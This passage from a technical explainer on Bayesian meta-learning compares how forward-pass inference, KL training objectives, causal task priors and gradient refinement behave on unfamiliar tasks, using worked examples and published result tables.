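The gradient of E is 11φ − 11. Starting from 0, gradient descent with step size 1/12 reaches 0.917 and then 0.993, because each step removes eleven twelfths of the remaining error. The curvature of E is 11, so a Laplace approximation also gives the correct variance, 1/11.

However, gradient descent corrects the error only if it takes several steps of a size that suits the new data. A learner that kept the step size of 1/6 from the five-observation tasks would reach 1.83 after one step, the same wrong answer as the network's. The next three steps would give 0.31, 1.58 and 0.52, with the error shrinking by only a sixth each time. With twelve or more observations, the steps would diverge.

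Training the network on support sets of varied sizes avoids this failure, provided the network can use the number of examples, n. The correct multiplier is 1/(n + 1), which a single fixed weight cannot represent but a network that receives n can learn. Gordon and colleagues found that VERSA remained accurate on handwritten characters when the number of examples per class differed from the number in training.

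A wrong prior is harder to correct. Suppose the true mean is 5, far outside the range of the training tasks, and five observations sum to 25. Bayes' rule with the old prior gives a mean of 25/6, or 4.17, and a 95% interval from 3.37 to 4.97, which misses the true mean. The network gives the same answer, and gradient steps on E converge to it. With a hundred observations that average 5, the exact posterior mean would be 4.95, but few-shot tasks have far fewer. Under the prior, a sum of 25 is 4.6 standard deviations from its expected value, which suggests that the task is unlike the training tasks, but the posterior variance is still 1/6 because it does not depend on the observed values.

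### Training objectives when the model is wrong

*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compares two objectives for training a network that maps a dataset S to an approximate posterior q(φ | S) over the parameters φ of a chosen model. The two objectives use the KL divergence between q(φ | S) and the true posterior p(φ | S) in opposite directions.

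The forward objective, KL(p ‖ q), needs simulated data. Each training step draws parameters from the prior, simulates a dataset from them and increases the probability that q gives to those parameters. Variational inference minimises the reverse objective, KL(q ‖ p). This objective does not require the parameters that generated each dataset, so the network can also train on real data that do not follow the chosen model.

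In one test, the chosen model was a small neural network, but the test data came from either a linear process or a Gaussian process. The table gives the squared errors when q was a normalising flow, a flexible distribution made by transforming a simple one.

| Training | Linear test data | Gaussian-process test data |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, simulated data | 7.949 | 8.557 |
| Reverse KL, simulated data | 0.347 | 0.120 |
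| Reverse KL, data from the test process | 0.346 | 0.055 |

Unfamiliar data is not the main cause of the large errors in the first row, because forward KL also did badly when the data matched the model. In nonlinear regression with one input, its error was 16.11, against 0.39 for reverse KL. A neural network's posterior has many peaks, and forward KL tends to spread q across both the peaks and the poor weights between them. The error measure also penalises spread, because it averages the errors of individual draws instead of scoring the average prediction. In the five-observation example, draws from the exact posterior would score worse than its mean by 1/6.

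Comparing the two reverse KL rows better shows the effect of unfamiliar data. Training on data from the Gaussian process more than halved the error, while training on linear data made no difference. But this remedy requires datasets from the new process in advance, so those tasks are no longer unfamiliar.

Mittal and colleagues also applied networks trained only on simulated data to real tables from OpenML, a public collection. With a transformer and a normalising flow, accuracy in nonlinear classification was 78.2% for reverse KL and 61.7% for forward KL, compared with 50.8% for parameters drawn from the prior. But in linear classification with a recurrent network and a flow, forward KL did better, reaching 76.5% compared with 66.3% for reverse KL.

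Better predictions did not always mean a better posterior. One experiment estimated the centres of two clusters, where swapping the clusters' labels gives an equally good answer. Training with forward KL captured both answers, while training with reverse KL tended to capture only one. Choosing the objective by prediction error could therefore lose the alternative explanations that a posterior is supposed to provide.

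### Predictions far from the observed points

Calibration can also fail when only the query is unfamiliar. In their work on Alzheimer's disease, Hoffmann and Klein prove that a common kind of classifier becomes overconfident when it predicts for a time far from those in the patient's history. The classifier's hidden units use the ReLU function, so its scores are piecewise linear in the inputs. Far enough from the history, the scores follow straight lines, and the gap between the top two classes keeps growing. If the gap grew from zero by 0.5 per year, a two-class model's confidence would be 73% after two years and 99.3% after ten, even with no new evidence about the patient.

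A Bayesian last layer limits this growth. If the slope of the gap is uncertain, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, some draws of the weights favour the other class. The average confidence then approaches 84%, the probability that the slope is positive, instead of 100%. But it does not return to 50%, which would be correct if the history no longer contained any information.

In a simulation with 1,000 artificial patients and ten levels of severity, the models learned from a window of about 14 months and then made predictions up to four and a half years outside it. Near the observed points, the deterministic and Bayesian versions had practically the same accuracy (78%) and the same Brier score (0.32). Far from those points, accuracy fell to 14% for both, but the Bayesian version was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.39 compared with 0.64 for the deterministic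 version.

An error of 0.39 is still poor. If all of it is overconfidence, the model gave its predictions an average probability of about 53%, and 14% of them were right. The Bayesian version's Brier score of 1.15 was better than the deterministic version's 1.44, but worse than the 0.90 it would have scored by giving each of the ten levels a probability of 10%.

On real patients, using each person's history reduced calibration error more than adding the Bayesian layer did. For scans from 2016–2022, the error was 0.52 for a network that ignored the history, 0.22 for the meta-learner without the Bayesian layer, and 0.18 for the meta-learner with it.

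### A prior for each task

If the shared prior does not suit a new task, one solution is to move it. In the example with a true mean of 5, moving the prior's centre from 0 to 4.5 would give a posterior mean of (25 + 4.5)/6 = 4.92. Moving it the wrong way, to −3, would give 3.67, which is worse than leaving it at 0. Researchers call it negative transfer when what a learner carries over from earlier tasks makes it do worse than if it had trained on the new task alone.

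Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, use causal information to decide where to move the prior. They extend Ravi and Beatson's model by giving each task t a short vector zₜ that describes its causal mechanism, such as how strongly other diseases affect the one to be predicted. The prior for the task's weights becomes

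φₜ ~ N(μ + Wzₜ, σ²I)

where meta-training learns the shared mean μ and the matrix W. Tasks with similar causes therefore start from similar priors.

For a new task, z is unknown. The method asks an expert whether the new task is more similar to training task i or to training task j, and allows for occasional mistakes by modelling the chance of choosing i as

Φ(‖z − zⱼ‖ − ‖z − zᵢ‖)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Variational inference turns the answers into an estimate of z. Each question is the one with the highest expected information about z, and the usual budget is 20 questions.

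Mäkinen and colleagues prove two results about moving the prior. Let R(z) be the expected loss of weights drawn from the prior at z, before any adaptation, and let M be the largest possible loss. Then

|R(z₁) − R(z₂)| ≤ M ‖W‖ ‖z₁ − z₂‖ / 2σ

A small error in z can therefore change the loss by only a limited amount, but the bound can be very loose. The simulations used σ = 0.05 and ‖W‖ at most 0.5. With these values, the bound can exceed M once the distance passes 0.2, and the simulated shifts went up to 4.

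Their other result gives a condition for reducing negative transfer. The moved prior does at least as well as the shared one if the error in locating the new task is less than a constant times the task's distance from the average training task. The proof assumes that the best weights for the new task are exactly μ + Wz, which might not hold for a truly new mechanism. The theorem compares the method only with a shared prior, so it does not rule out the method doing worse than no transfer.

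The main test used the health records of 220,571 people in the UK Biobank. The models trained on nine diseases and then adapted to four others. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a person who later develops the disease receives a higher risk score than one who does not. The causal vectors come from invariant causal prediction, a method for finding predictors whose relationship with the outcome is the same across groups of people.

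| New disease | No transfer | Deep kernel transfer | Causal prior, simulated expert | Causal prior, reference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.791 | 0.809 | 0.820 | 0.816 |
| Asthma | 0.587 | 0.601 | 0.620 | 0.622 |
| Transient ischaemic attack | 0.646 | 0.652 | 0.655 | 0.673 |
| Heart attack | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

The gains are clearest for the two lung diseases, which were also the furthest from the average training disease. For heart attacks, the version with expert feedback did slightly worse than no transfer, which the method is meant to prevent. This did not happen with the reference vector, so the problem came from estimating z.

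A program answered the questions in place of a doctor, using causal vectors computed from a larger dataset that included the new diseases. Mäkinen and colleagues also tuned every method on validation data from the new diseases, which someone facing a truly unfamiliar task might not have. The area under the ROC curve measures only ranking, so the test does not show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

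### Refining a forward pass

A hybrid method starts with a forward pass and then takes gradient steps on the new task. These steps can correct a poor first estimate on an unfamiliar task, though they may be unnecessary on a familiar one. In the ten-observation example, steps of size 1/12 from the network's answer of 1.83 reach 1.069 and then 1.006. This is hardly better than starting from 0, so a forward pass that is badly wrong saves almost no gradient steps.

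Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned the parameters that their in-context networks had inferred on the OpenML tables. This converged much faster than fine-tuning parameters drawn from the prior. But it searched for the single most probable setting, so a user who wants uncertainty estimates also needs to refine the variance or fit a Laplace approximation at the end.

The steps can also be learned. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to take the current parameters and a small batch of the task's data and return improved parameters. It runs repeatedly, with a new batch each time. It can receive the examples, the gradient of the loss on them, or both. The table gives error rates on unfamiliar images for a linear classifier whose weights the transformer infers.

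| Input to each step | Digits to clothing, 1 step | Digits to clothing, 10 steps | ImageNet to CIFAR-10, 1 step | ImageNet to CIFAR-10, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 66.7% | 43.5% | 44.9% | 14.7% |
| Examples | 40.5% | 35.3% | 60.9% | 28.8% |
| Both | 48.2% | 32.0% | 70.2% | 24.8% |

Ten steps were better than one in every row, which supports refinement. Gradients alone were best both on new ImageNet tasks and when moving from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, so their advantage is not specific to unfamiliar data. Mittal and colleagues suggest that gradients are a more reliable guide when there are many parameters to infer.

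More learned steps do not always help. Another version refines its predictions directly, without task parameters. When it inferred the causal order of 20 variables with unfamiliar nonlinear relationships, its error was 0.51 after one step, 0.33 after five and 0.61 after ten. Training optimises only the improvement from a single step, so a long series of steps is not guaranteed to converge. All these results measure error rather than calibration.

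Refinement uses up some of the time that a forward pass saves. In the earlier count for a 5-way, 5-shot task, VERSA needed 100 passes through the feature extractor and five-step MAML needed 450. Adding five gradient steps on the whole network would raise VERSA's total to 475. Refining only the last layer would add little work but could not correct unsuitable features. A method that refines each prediction separately must repeat its steps for every query.

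Gradient steps also need an objective. VERSA has no explicit prior, so refining its task weights on the support set alone would tend to overfit. A prior-fitted network does not output task weights, so gradient steps would have to fine-tune the network itself.

When the prior is explicit, a single gradient can show whether refinement is worthwhile. For ten observations, the gradient of E at the network's answer of 1.83 is 9.17, a clear sign of error. For five observations, the gradient at the network's answer is zero, as it should be. It is also zero when the five observations sum to 25, so this check can detect faulty inference but not a faulty prior.
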